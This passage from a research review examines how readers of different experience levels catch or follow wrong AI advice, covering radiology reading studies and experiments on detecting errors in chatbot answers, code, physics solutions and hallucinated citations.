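Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, included the unaided readings that the mammography experiment lacked. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries that can burst, in 20 scans. They read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with a commercial AI system and once without it. The researchers used natural errors, searching a radiology practice's records for scans on which the software had mistaken something harmless, such as a loop in a blood vessel, for an aneurysm. Ten of the 20 scans had at least one such error. The radiologists rated each section of artery from 1 (an aneurysm is certainly not present) to 4 (certainly present).

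On sections the AI had wrongly marked, the three inexperienced readers, all trainees, gave a rating of 1 in 63.3% of cases without the AI and 23.3% with it. Among the three moderately experienced readers, the share fell from 60.0% to 46.7%, which could be due to chance. Among the three very experienced readers, it was 63.3% with and without the AI. The three groups were about equally confident when working alone, so they differed in how they responded to the AI's mark.

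Some of the trainees may only have moved from "certainly not" to "likely not", but they also advised a follow-up MRI scan for 21 of the 30 wrong findings with the AI, compared with 9 without it. The very experienced readers recommended slightly fewer scans.

The trainees also gained the most from the AI. Alone they found 69% of the aneurysms, and with the AI they found all of them. Their specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared, fell from 0.81 to 0.66, though with so few scans that fall could also be chance. A trainee who follows every mark will repeat the AI's errors along with its correct findings. The very experienced readers found 94% alone and 97% with the AI, so they had little to gain from following it.

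Kim and colleagues chose scans on which the AI had made correct or incorrect marks, so they did not test what happens when the AI overlooks an aneurysm. Many of their readers assumed the software was tuned to miss very little and worried little about misses. That assumption may be dangerous. AuntMinnie's radiology news report *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which the median share of cancers that readers detected fell from 71% to 39% when the AI's suggestion was a false negative. The readers also looked at those cases less often and for less time, and knowledge can't help with a lesion that a radiologist hardly looks at.

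### Students, radiographers and residents

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, studied 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers, the professionals who take X-ray images. Each judged whether three sets of X-rays of the arm or hand showed an abnormality, first without help, then after seeing a heatmap of the areas that had most influenced the AI, and finally after seeing its yes-or-no verdict with a percentage confidence. The AI had performed well in the laboratory but was right on 12 of the 21 examinations in the study. It gave one of its wrong verdicts with 99.3% confidence.

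On the examinations that the AI got wrong, the students' accuracy fell from 59.0% to 49.4% and the radiographers' from 68.6% to 64.3%. These falls of 9.6 and 4.3 percentage points are thin evidence that qualification halves the harm from wrong advice. They are averages across examinations, and the figures after the AI's verdict rest on only 53 decisions by students and 39 by radiographers. Pooling the decisions instead gives falls of 6.4 and 4.1 points, and the gap between the groups is then about one answer. Rainey and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the groups in any condition. Participants also used their own devices, 43% of them phones, which may have kept the radiographers from making full use of their skill.

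The groups differed more clearly in how often they changed their initial diagnosis after seeing the AI's verdict, which students reported doing 32.7% of the time and radiographers 19.3%. Radiographers still benefited from correct advice, which raised their accuracy by 14.7 points and the students' by 13.0.

Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, compared ten radiology residents (doctors training in the specialty) in their first three years with ten in their fourth or fifth. All had completed a rotation in breast imaging. They read written reports of 15 invented cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. Each case had two versions, one with a sound estimate and one with an estimate that was wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points. Half of the residents saw one version of each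 case and half saw the other, so differences between the cases can't explain the results.

The early-stage residents recommended the right next step, such as a biopsy or routine screening, in 77.3% of cases when the AI's risk estimate was sound and in 45.3% when it was wrong. Among the advanced residents, the share changed little, from 90.7% to 89.3%. The early-stage residents' accuracy fell most, from 92% to 48%, when the AI gave a cancer too low a risk. After adjusting for the type of case, the advanced residents' odds of following the wrong advice were about one eleventh of the early-stage residents' odds.

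Some residents understood the report but recommended a next step that didn't follow from it. When the AI's estimate was wrong but residents had graded the findings correctly, they still chose the next step the AI implied in 19.4% of cases.

Fourth-year residents were right 89.3% of the time when given wrong AI advice, compared with 45.5% for radiologists with 15 years' practice in the mammography experiment. Differences between the tasks explain much of this gap. The mammography radiologists had to find and interpret an abnormality in an image, whereas the residents read a description of it. The wrong risk estimates were also far from the truth, so someone who knew what the described findings meant could see that the number did not fit. The advanced residents' median confidence in the wrong estimates was 1 on a five-point scale, compared with 3 for the early-stage residents.

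### Where experience made no difference

*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023), a pilot study by a team that included Dratsch, found no effect of experience. In the study, 92 radiologists graded 15 mammograms, one breast at a time. The researchers made 8 of the 30 AI suggestions wrong, six by one grade and two by two grades. The radiologists graded 78% of the breasts correctly when the suggestion was correct and 28% when it was wrong.

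Radiologists with little experience of AI tools or older detection software had a mean error of 0.05 grades, compared with 0.06 for those with more experience, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.817). Experience of reading mammograms made no significant difference either. These means are hard to interpret because grades that were too high cancelled out grades that were too low. The radiologists got 36% of the grades wrong, each by at least one grade, so the mean error would have been at least 0.36 if the direction of the errors were ignored. Two groups could therefore have the same mean error but make very different numbers of mistakes.

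The standard deviations, 0.83 and 0.84, are better evidence because they suggest that both groups made errors of similar size. The comparison gives no sign that using AI tools teaches radiologists to spot the tools' errors, but it is a weak test because it mixes decisions made with right and wrong suggestions, and 71% of the radiologists had no experience with such tools. Some participants first watched a video about the pitfalls and limitations of medical AI, but it made no significant difference to their errors.

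In this study, radiologists who read fewer than five mammograms a week and those who read more than 50 proportionally most often gave a correct grade despite a wrong AI suggestion. The radiologists spent longer on these decisions, 89 seconds compared with an average of 79. The pattern came from an exploratory analysis and may not recur.

*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) has the largest of these samples, with 140 radiologists who read chest X-rays with and without a real AI system. The radiologists gave a probability from 0 to 100 for each of 15 possible findings, and their error was the distance between each probability and a reference value. A radiologist benefited from the AI if this error shrank. Across all findings, the AI cut one radiologist's average error by 1.4 points and raised another's by 1.3, while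 unaided errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points.

Experience, specialty and previous use of AI tools did not reliably predict which radiologists would benefit from the AI. Those with more than six years of experience benefited about as much as those with less, and specialists in chest imaging benefited about as much as others. Previous use of AI tools made no difference overall. Yu and colleagues combined the three characteristics to predict how much each radiologist would benefit, then split the radiologists into two halves based on that prediction. The half predicted to benefit less improved by 0.091 points, and the half predicted to benefit more improved by 0.070.

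Directly measured skill was no better at predicting who benefited from AI. A good radiologist who misjudges an X-ray through bad luck when working alone will probably do better when she sees the same X-ray with the AI, which makes it look as if the AI helped a weak reader. This effect is called regression to the mean. Yu and colleagues avoided it by measuring skill on one set of patients and benefit on another. When they deliberately used the same patients for both, they found a strong but false relationship, in which each extra point of unaided error appeared to bring a third of a point more benefit. Earlier claims that AI helps weak radiologists most may have come partly from this mistake.

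The less accurate the AI's predictions were, the worse the radiologists performed with its help, both overall and on half of the 15 findings.

These results don't rule out that experience protects people from wrong advice, because Yu and colleagues measured the AI's net effect over all cases. A trainee might correct six errors by following good suggestions and make five new ones by following bad suggestions, while a specialist might correct two and make one. Both would end up one case better off, although the specialist resists bad advice much better. The trainees in the aneurysm study behaved somewhat like this, as they gained the most from the AI's correct marks and were misled the most by its wrong ones. The margins of error on the two group averages were also about 0.32 points either way, so the study could have missed a modest effect of experience.

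Reviews of studies that compare readers with and without AI also leave the question open. In the systematic review *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, 13 studies had enough data to compare readers by experience. Several suggested that less experienced readers gained more, but many of the subgroups had only one reader. *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging*, another review, reports the largest gains among trainees and non-specialists. In *The Added Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Physicians' Performance*, which covers chest imaging, results differ on whether less or more experienced doctors benefit most. Experienced doctors can also gain a lot. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (2026), a study of collapsed lungs, emergency medicine specialists improved by 42.6 points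 on subtle cases.

### Do years of practice stand for knowledge?

The table below shows the share of correct judgements that each group lost when the advice was wrong. For brain arteries, it instead shows the share of "certainly not present" ratings lost.

| Task | Compared with | Least experienced group | Most experienced group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | Correct advice | 75% (11 people) | 45% (5) |
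| Brain arteries | No AI | 63% (3) | 0% (3) |
| Arm and hand X-rays | No AI | 16% (54) | 6% (40) |
| Written breast reports | Correct advice | 41% (10) | 1% (10) |

Wrong AI advice hurt the more experienced group less each time, which is some evidence that experience helps, even though the difference for X-rays is weak. But the more experienced readers in these studies also differed in other ways. In the aneurysm study, the most experienced readers were certified neuroradiologists with three to ten years of experience in neuroradiological interventions. All three were men and the three trainees were women, though that is not a plausible explanation for the result. With only three people in a group, other differences can easily coincide with seniority.

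In two of the studies, specialised training is the part of experience most likely to have made the difference. The neuroradiologists had spent years on blood vessels in the brain, and the advanced residents had completed a rotation in breast imaging. The general radiologists in the aneurysm study had five to six and a half years of experience in radiology, and their results fell between those of the trainees and the specialists. In the study by Yu and colleagues, however, specialists in chest imaging benefited no more from the AI than non-specialists. That study is the only one of these that separated specialisation from years of practice, but it measured only net benefit.

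Years of experience are a rough guide to skill, even within a specialty. In *Effect of spatial resolution on the diagnostic performance of machine-learning radiomics model*, a study of lung cancer scans, a radiologist with 15 years of experience was more accurate without help than one with 26 years, and only the more senior of the two improved significantly with AI. Two readers are too few to generalize from, but they show that ranking people by years of experience can place a less skilled reader above a more skilled one.

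Seniority also brings confidence, which could be mistaken for knowledge in these experiments. The more experienced readers in the aneurysm study gave fewer unsure ratings. A confident radiologist will keep her own answer more often, whether the AI is right or wrong. In the pilot study with 92 radiologists, those who disagreed with the AI were wrong 70% of the time. So a low rate of following wrong advice is evidence of knowledge only if the same people still accept correct advice, as the qualified radiographers did.

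Junior staff may also defer to AI for reasons other than ignorance. Two radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it. A trainee who orders a scan under that pressure has noticed the error but follows it up anyway, so knowing more about aneurysms wouldn't change her decision, though having more authority might.

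The reference answers may also favour senior readers. Kim and colleagues took theirs from two senior neuroradiologists, and only one of the 20 patients had undergone the more definitive test, an X-ray of the arteries with injected dye. In the study of residents, two radiologists decided the right answers for invented cases. Specialists tend to agree with each other, so part of the advantage of experience in these studies could be agreement with people who have similar training.

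The AI in most of these experiments was also far less accurate than a hospital would accept. It was wrong in 30% of its suggestions in the main part of the mammography experiment, 27% in the pilot, 43% of its verdicts on X-rays and half of the risk estimates that the residents saw. AI support looks more useful in real screening. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed the MASAI trial, in which Swedish researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to mammogram screening with or without AI support. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard programme, and correctly cleared the same share of healthy women. Sánchez classes findings from simulated reading experiments as signals that need confirmation. The trial measured the net effect of an accurate system, not whether senior radiologists caught more of its mistakes than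 junior ones.

Together, the studies suggest that people trained in the exact task are less likely than beginners to give up a correct judgement when the AI is wrong. There is little evidence that further years of practice add much protection among people who are already qualified, and the best-designed study found no sign that experience changes how much radiologists benefit from AI overall.

Doctors may also learn less from years of practice than they used to. Sánchez describes a colonoscopy study in which doctors' rate of finding precancerous growths without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began using AI routinely. This is a single before-and-after comparison, so something else may have caused the drop. If the effect is real, a radiologist who has spent ten years working with AI may be worse at catching its errors than one who spent those years without it.

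## Experts and novices judging answers from language models

When an AI marks an aneurysm on a scan, the radiologist has one claim to judge. A chatbot's reply to a patient might run to several paragraphs and make a dozen claims, one of them false. The reader has to work out which claim to doubt before she can use what she knows to check it.

Text can also be wrong in more ways than a grade or a mark. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023) compared ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions with the accepted human answers on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help each other. It found incorrect information in 52% of ChatGPT's answers. Of these, 54% had conceptual errors, meaning ChatGPT had misunderstood the question, and 36% had factual errors, such as an invented link. Faulty code appeared in 28% and wrong terminology in 12%, and some answers had several kinds of error. When one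 user asked how to use the "public" and "private" settings in C++, ChatGPT instead described the benefits of encapsulation, the broader principle behind them. Every sentence in a reply like that may be true, so a reader can check each fact and find nothing wrong.

Readers may treat the reasons a language model gives as evidence for its conclusion, although the same model wrote both. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) cites research in which explanations made people rely more on AI recommendations even when the explanations were wrong.

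Good style can also hide errors, at least for a while. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), language models took the written exam for members of Poland's National Board of Appeal, which hears disputes about public contracts. None of the models wrote a judgment that was consistent, logically sound and based on the right provisions, and some cited statutes that do not exist. But GPT-4.1's text was almost indistinguishable from a professionally drafted document, and at first even the expert jury thought the judgments looked legally valid. The jurors then found the faults because they had to mark the papers. A client would probably not look past the first impression.

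### Medical answers with planted errors

The most direct comparison of experts and novices is *MEDHALU* (Agarwal, Jin and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 2,077 health questions that medical experts had already answered and told GPT-3.5 to write plausible but wrong answers to about three quarters of them. Some wrong answers contradicted established facts. For example, one blamed pneumonia mainly on cold air and dairy products. Others contradicted themselves or failed to answer the question.

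Agarwal and colleagues had thirty people with a degree in health or medicine and thirty without one judge a sample of 500 answers. Three people from each group read each batch of 50 and had two hours, a little over two minutes per answer. Several language models, including GPT-4, also judged the answers.

Each person's score was a macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1. For the answers a person flags as wrong, F1 combines the share that are wrong with the share of all wrong answers that the person flagged. Macro-F1 averages this with the same calculation for the answers the person accepts, so people can't score well just by flagging everything. If three quarters of the answers are wrong, someone who flags everything is right 75% of the time but has a macro-F1 of only about 0.43.

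| Macro-F1 | All | Questions based on a health website | Questions about medication | Letters from the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical experts | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Laypeople | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

GPT-4 did no better than the laypeople overall, though it dates from 2023 and newer models may do better. Agarwal and colleagues also report the average of the share of wrong answers flagged and the share of right answers accepted, which is easier to interpret because guessing gives 0.50. The experts scored 0.84 on the website questions and the laypeople 0.75. On the letters, which members of the public had sent to the US National Library of Medicine, the experts scored 0.58 and the laypeople 0.54, so neither group did much better than guessing.

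The letters averaged about 42 words, against seven or eight for the other questions. In one, an airport worker with shingles asked when it was safe to go back to work among hundreds of people a day. A reader judging the answer has to decide whether the advice is both true and right for that person. Many people ask chatbots about their own situations like this, so the letters may be a better guide than the short questions to how well people catch errors in everyday use.

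The experts said they had checked answers against sources such as the NHS website and UpToDate, a reference work for doctors, so the gap between the groups does not come only from what people already knew. Part of the experts' advantage may have been knowing where to look and how to read what they found. They were not specialists in the topics of the questions, since the researchers required only a degree in health or medicine.

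There is some doubt about the answer key as well. One answer that counted as an error told someone with a broken eardrum to be very careful because hydrogen peroxide can do damage. That advice is vague but not false, and a doctor could reasonably accept it. Agarwal and colleagues write that the experts agreed with the key almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.83, yet the experts' accuracy against the key was between 59% and 81%. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so it can't be higher than the plain rate of agreement. The two figures therefore can't describe the same judgements, and the paper doesn't resolve the conflict.

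Experts and novices can perform similarly when a language model's answers are correct, even if novices would do worse when the answers are wrong. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, 28 physicians at four levels of experience diagnosed five cases of rare blood disease. Working alone, the blood specialists scored significantly higher than the others. After all the physicians had read a language model's candidate diagnoses, the researchers found no significant differences between the levels, but with seven physicians at each level, they could easily have missed a real one. They also measured how much the physicians' scores improved, but not how often each group adopted a wrong diagnosis, which is where the specialists' knowledge would matter most.

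### Tutors and the "paradox of expertise"

Praising a student's effort works better than saying "good job" or praising talent. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how well 47 trained tutors and 48 paid participants recruited through the website Prolific could recognise effective praise. After a short training module, everyone judged whether tutors' replies to a student were effective praise. In most conditions they also saw GPT-4's verdict on each reply. The wrong verdicts were GPT-4's own, but the researchers chose the replies so that it was right on 16 of every 20.

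The table shows the share of replies that each group misjudged. This share measures overreliance when the label shown was wrong and underreliance when it was right.

| | AI wrong: tutors | AI wrong: online | AI right: tutors | AI right: online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI shown | 51.6% | 53.6% | 25.1% | 22.3% |
| Label only | 66.0% | 75.5% | 20.6% | 13.4% |
| Label and highlighted phrases | 65.4% | 79.2% | 20.2% | 9.9% |
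| Label and written reasoning | 75.0% | 79.7% | 15.6% | 11.5% |
| Label, highlights and reasoning | 71.8% | 83.9% | 16.0% | 8.3% |

With the label alone, the tutors followed wrong advice less often than the online participants (66.0% against 75.5%). When GPT-4 added written reasoning, the gap shrank to about five points and was no longer statistically significant. But the gap was 12 points and significant again when participants saw highlighted phrases as well as reasoning, so these results don't show that reasoning removes the tutors' advantage. There is firmer evidence that reasoning made people across the whole sample more inclined to agree with GPT-4 whether it was right or wrong, which raised overreliance and reduced underreliance.

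The first row of the table shows that people without AI misjudged more than half of the replies that GPT-4 mislabelled. These replies were hard for everyone, so a large part of the 66.0% and 75.5% error rates would have occurred anyway. *Beyond AI advice* separates the effect of the labels from this difficulty by dividing the actual change by the potential change. The tutors judged 48.4% of these replies correctly alone and 34.0% with the wrong label, so they lost about 30% of their correct judgements. The online participants lost about 47%. Correct labels also influenced the tutors less, removing 18% of their own mistakes compared with 40% of the online participants'.

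Chen and colleagues did not calculate d′ or c, but the group averages give rough values. With the label alone, d′ was about the same for the tutors (0.41) and the online participants (0.42), but c was lower for the tutors (0.62) than for the online participants (0.90). The tutors were therefore more willing to reject GPT-4's verdict but no better at telling when it was wrong. Adding the written reasoning raised the tutors' c to about 0.84 and changed their d′ only slightly, to about 0.34, so the reasoning seems mainly to have made them more accepting. These values come from averages over people who each saw only four wrong labels per condition, so the differences in c are more informative than the small differences in d′.

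Chen and colleagues call their result a paradox of expertise. Averaged over all the conditions, including the one without AI, the tutors were right 71.2% of the time and the online participants, who were novices, 74.7%. The novices did better because they usually followed the AI, which was usually right, while the tutors relied more on their own judgement. GPT-4 alone was right 80% of the time, more often than either group.

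The tutors may not have had real expertise in this task, though. Without AI, they were right 69.6% of the time, compared with 71.4% for the online participants, so they had no measurable advantage. They were also much younger, with an average age of 22 compared with 39. Chen and colleagues suggest that the tutors overrode GPT-4 out of scepticism or confidence in their own expertise, and confidence without greater skill would produce this pattern. A group that really was better at judging praise might have had a higher d′ and made fewer errors of both kinds than the novices.

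The paradox also depends on how accurate the AI is. Compared with the online participants, the tutors judged 9.5 more of every 100 replies correctly when the label was wrong and 7.2 fewer when it was right. If these rates stayed the same, the tutors' scepticism would make them more accurate overall only with an AI that was right less than about 57% of the time. With an AI that was right 80% of the time, they made three extra false alarms for every extra error they caught.

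### Programmers and engineering students

Programmers can test an answer by running it, which readers of prose can't do. The researchers who analysed the Stack Overflow questions also ran a small experiment with 12 programmers, mostly students, with three to eight years of experience. Each had 20 minutes to compare ChatGPT's answers with human ones on up to eight questions. ChatGPT's answers to five of the eight were wrong. The programmers could run code and search the web, but they couldn't use Stack Overflow or ChatGPT. All of them tested code from at least one answer, but they still failed to recognise 39% of the wrong answers.

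Half of the 12 programmers blamed their own lack of expertise for missing wrong answers, but the researchers found no significant relation between missing them and being unfamiliar with the topic. With so few people, who each got through about five questions, the study could have detected only a strong relation. Seven programmers said that ChatGPT's logical explanations and easy-to-read solutions had persuaded them. The programmers correctly guessed which answer came from ChatGPT about 81% of the time, so they must have accepted many wrong answers that they believed ChatGPT had written.

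Running the code helped less than one might expect because of the kinds of mistakes ChatGPT made. Only 2% of its code errors were syntax errors, which a computer reports automatically. Logic errors made up 48%, and 39% were misuses of ready-made functions, including some that ChatGPT had invented. Code with faulty logic often runs without an error message and produces the wrong result. These figures describe the ChatGPT of 2023, and the 52% error rate is long out of date. The 39% miss rate is harder to update, because newer models make fewer errors but the remaining ones may be harder to see.

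Tests can reveal errors that programmers would otherwise have to notice themselves. Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, studied 917 students in an introductory C course. The students described a task in words, and a language model wrote the program. If the program was correct, the system replaced it with a version containing a small planted bug, such as a sorting loop that started from the wrong position. The students saw which tests the program failed. They edited the code directly more often after a planted bug than after the model's own failures, and their next attempt succeeded more often. The model's own failures often arose because the student had described the task badly. The study measured how well students repair errors that tests have revealed, so it doesn't show how many they would have found by reading the code.

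Engineering students did much better than the programmers. Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students’ Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, showed 38 students four physics problems with solutions by GPT-5.1, two of them wrong. All the students had taken or were taking a course in mechanics or in electricity and magnetism. They accepted wrong solutions in 6 of 76 judgements (7.9%) and rejected correct ones in 16 of 76 (21.1%). This gives a d′ of about 2.2 and a c of about −0.3, which means they were good at telling right from wrong and leaned towards rejecting solutions. One sentence in the paper's results wrongly describes the students as worse at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting correct ones, but the paper's figures and discussion are consistent.

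The students succeeded because each problem was a multiple-choice question on basic concepts, so they could work out the answer and compare it with GPT-5.1's, and because half of the solutions were wrong. Twelve of the 16 false alarms came from a single problem on electricity and magnetism. The study used four problems and had no comparison group without physics training, so it doesn't show how much the courses contributed.

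Knowing the subject is especially useful for catching errors that a model makes repeatedly. When Deutsch and Oca gave GPT-5.1 each of the two problems with wrong solutions 100 times, it chose the same wrong option in most of the trials. Asking a chatbot the same question again is a common way to check its answer, but here that would usually have confirmed the error, while a student who understood the physics could catch it without asking again.

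In *Beyond Correctness*, Shakiba and Chaffey (2026) analysed journals in which 145 first-year software engineering students at the University of Sydney recorded their use of AI tools in coursework. The students rated 790 of 962 outputs (82%) as "perfect". They reported minor flaws in 167 and major hallucinations in only five.

Shakiba and Chaffey did not score the outputs independently, and they write that the ratings describe perceived correctness. So the 82% may mean that the outputs were good, or that the students missed their flaws. The journal also made "perfect" the easiest rating to give, because students who chose anything lower had to describe what they had done about the problem.

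The students reported stepping in in 172 cases. In 74.4% of these they thought the output didn't suit the task, for example because it was too generic or went beyond the scope of the project. Only 16.9% involved something they considered incorrect. This may be largely because the course centred on design, where many outputs can't be strictly right or wrong. Beginners also know their own projects even if they know little software engineering, so it isn't surprising that they notice a poor fit more readily than a technical mistake.

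### The cost of rejecting correct answers

The tutors and the engineering students each rejected about a fifth of the AI's correct answers. Whether that is a fault depends on how often the AI is right and on the consequences of a needless rejection. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial in UK classrooms in which human tutors checked messages drafted by LearnLM, Google's model for teaching, before students saw them. The tutors flagged factual errors in five of 3,617 drafts, about 0.1%. In one, LearnLM gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2, and the tutor changed it to 3. The true number of errors may be higher, since nobody counted the ones the tutors missed.

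If these tutors had behaved like those in the study by Chen and colleagues, who rejected 20.6% of right labels and 34% of wrong ones, they would have thrown out about 740 good messages to catch one or two bad ones. That would take up a lot of time in a classroom, but it might be justified in a hospital, where a wrong dose can kill.

Studies of real use can make it look as though people reject too much AI advice. For example, *Do Students Rely on AI?* (Zheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) analysed 315 conversations in which 182 university students used ChatGPT-4 during science, economics and public health quizzes in autumn 2023. Students ignored correct and relevant advice and got the question wrong in 14.6% of the conversations, but followed incorrect advice and got it wrong in only 4.1%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that students did not over-rely on AI.

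But ChatGPT gave correct and relevant advice in 212 conversations and wrong advice in 56, so students had many more chances to make the first mistake. They made it in 46 of the 212 conversations (22%) and made the second in 13 of the 56 (23%), so the two mistakes were about equally likely.

| | Followed the advice | Did not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice correct and relevant (212) | 131 (62%) | 81 (38%) |
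| Advice wrong (56) | 30 (54%) | 26 (46%) |

The table counts every conversation of these two kinds, regardless of the student's final answer. Students followed wrong advice almost as often as right advice, which gives a d′ of about 0.2. Of the 131 who followed correct advice, 66 still got the question wrong.

These figures are rough, because GPT-4o decided whether each piece of advice was correct and whether the student followed it. Its labels agreed with human labels more than 85% of the time, but the researchers checked fewer than 30 conversations. Of the 30 students GPT-4o labelled as following wrong advice, 17 reached the right answer, so some labels are probably wrong or some errors were harmless. Zheng and colleagues also didn't measure how much each student knew, so this is evidence about students in general, not experts.

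In work by Küper and colleagues, people with more domain expertise were more open to technology but trusted AI systems less and relied on them less. If experts rely less on AI because they know more, they should reject wrong answers more often without rejecting many more right ones. The medical graduates in the study by Agarwal and colleagues come closest to this, since they scored higher than laypeople on an average that counts both accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones as mistakes. The tutors relied less on AI but did not judge its answers better.

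### Which errors expertise exposes

None of these experiments measured experts and novices separately on different kinds of error. Agarwal and colleagues broke their results down by type of error only for the language models. GPT-4 did best at finding answers that contradicted themselves, which a careful reader can notice without medical knowledge. The conclusions below about people are therefore partly inferred from the errors that experts found or missed in practice.

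Expertise probably helps most in catching factual errors. An expert already knows the right fact and only has to compare it with the answer, although experiments on the Moses illusion showed that people sometimes fail to make the comparison. Most of the wrong answers in MedHalu were of a kind that this comparison would catch, and the medical graduates caught more of them than the laypeople did.

Domain knowledge should also help with misapplied concepts, where each statement is plausible but an idea is used where it doesn't belong. One of the scientists interviewed by Martin-Boyle and colleagues noticed that an answer relied on two states that can't occur together. Someone outside the field would have no reason to see a problem. The engineering students' results also support this, since GPT-5.1's errors concerned basic concepts that the students had studied. The experiment with Stack Overflow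 answers is weak evidence against it.

Many experts have missed invented sources. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) lists 100 AI-generated citations, either to work that does not exist or with false details, in papers that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted in 2025. Three to five expert reviewers had read each paper. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 papers with at least one hallucinated reference among those published at three major language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) counted 3 such references in the 2025 proceedings of a computing education conference and 17 in its 2026 proceedings.

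Reviewers may have caught other invented citations before publication, and these counts can't show how many. The published errors got past both the papers' authors and the reviewers, many of whom build language models for a living, probably because they didn't check the references. Reviewers concentrate on methods, novelty and results, and nobody asks them to confirm that each reference exists. Similarly, when the system gave full citations, only one of the ten scientists interviewed set out to check them, and the others found false ones by accident.

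Domain knowledge may even make invented citations harder to spot, because a made-up title that joins a familiar author to a familiar topic looks more convincing to someone who knows both. This is a guess, though it fits the finding of Oliveira and colleagues that the way a text cites sources can mask its factual errors. Anyone can check whether a title exists by searching for it, even without expertise.

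An omission leaves no false statement for the reader to spot, and omissions are common. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* compared hospital records written by physicians and by two language models for patients with acute poisoning. GPT-5.1 left out an average of 1.45 items per record and the physicians 0.68, while both fabricated about a quarter of an item per record. The study didn't test who would notice these errors.

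Whether an expert notices a gap probably depends on what is missing. The scientist who judged the answer about the microphone array missed nothing because they knew the whole story. A doctor knows what a complete record should contain, so she would notice a missing entry for kidney function. But if the AI left out one of the three drugs a patient had taken, a doctor who had never met the patient could not tell from medical training alone.

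Errors at the edge of a person's specialty are the least studied. The general radiologists in the aneurysm study fell between the trainees and the specialists, which suggests that protection against AI errors fades gradually as the task moves away from a person's daily work. The medical graduates in MedHalu judged questions on every topic in the sample, and they probably missed some errors on topics they had last studied as students. But Agarwal and colleagues didn't record how far each question lay from each reader's work. A dietitian who specialises in cancer and asks a chatbot about kidney disease would recognise the vocabulary and follow the reasoning. She might catch more errors than a layperson, or she might only feel surer of the answer.

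## General education and reasoning ability

The retired history teacher can judge the dietary advice only with what a good general education gave her.

Psychologists measure three traits that might help her, none of which is a measure of schooling. Fluid intelligence is the ability to reason and solve new problems without relying on prior knowledge. Cognitive reflection is the tendency to override an intuitive wrong answer and work out a better one. Need for cognition is how much people enjoy effortful thinking, not how well they do it. It gave people slight protection in the experiments by Jones and colleagues.

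Researchers usually measure cognitive reflection with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but the answer that comes to mind is 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the pair $1.20. According to *The Behavioural Reflection Test* (2026), scores correlate with need for cognition, but the classic puzzles are now so familiar that a right answer may not show that someone stopped to reflect.

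### Puzzles with a chatbot that is wrong half the time

Shaw and Nave (2026), in the Wharton School preprint *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave seven puzzles of this type to nearly 1,400 people in three experiments. For each puzzle, most participants could ask ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) anything they liked before typing their own answer. Hidden instructions made ChatGPT give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short rationale. Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender".

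In the first experiment, 238 people could use the chatbot and 121 worked without it. The first group opened it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. After opening it, they followed its answer 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong.

The 79.8% figure is the source for press reports such as ETV Bharat's *Less Accurate, More Confident* (2026), which states that people accept incorrect AI answers 80% of the time. The figure excludes puzzles on which people never opened the chatbot. If those are counted, people followed a wrong answer from ChatGPT on about 42% of the puzzles for which its answer was wrong (0.528 × 0.798). The 79.8% figure also includes people who would have made the same mistake alone, since the wrong answers were ones that people already find tempting. Participants without the chatbot got 54% of the puzzles wrong.

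In the pooled data from all three experiments, people who opened the chatbot and received a wrong answer followed it in 73.2% of cases. They rejected it and solved the puzzle in 19.7%, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong in 7.1%.

| | Solved without AI | Solved, AI right | Solved, AI wrong | Rejected a wrong AI answer | Rejected a right AI answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 20.2% | 7.3% |
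| Third experiment, no rewards | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 20.0% | 12.4% |
| Third experiment, rewards and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 42.3% | 7.8% |

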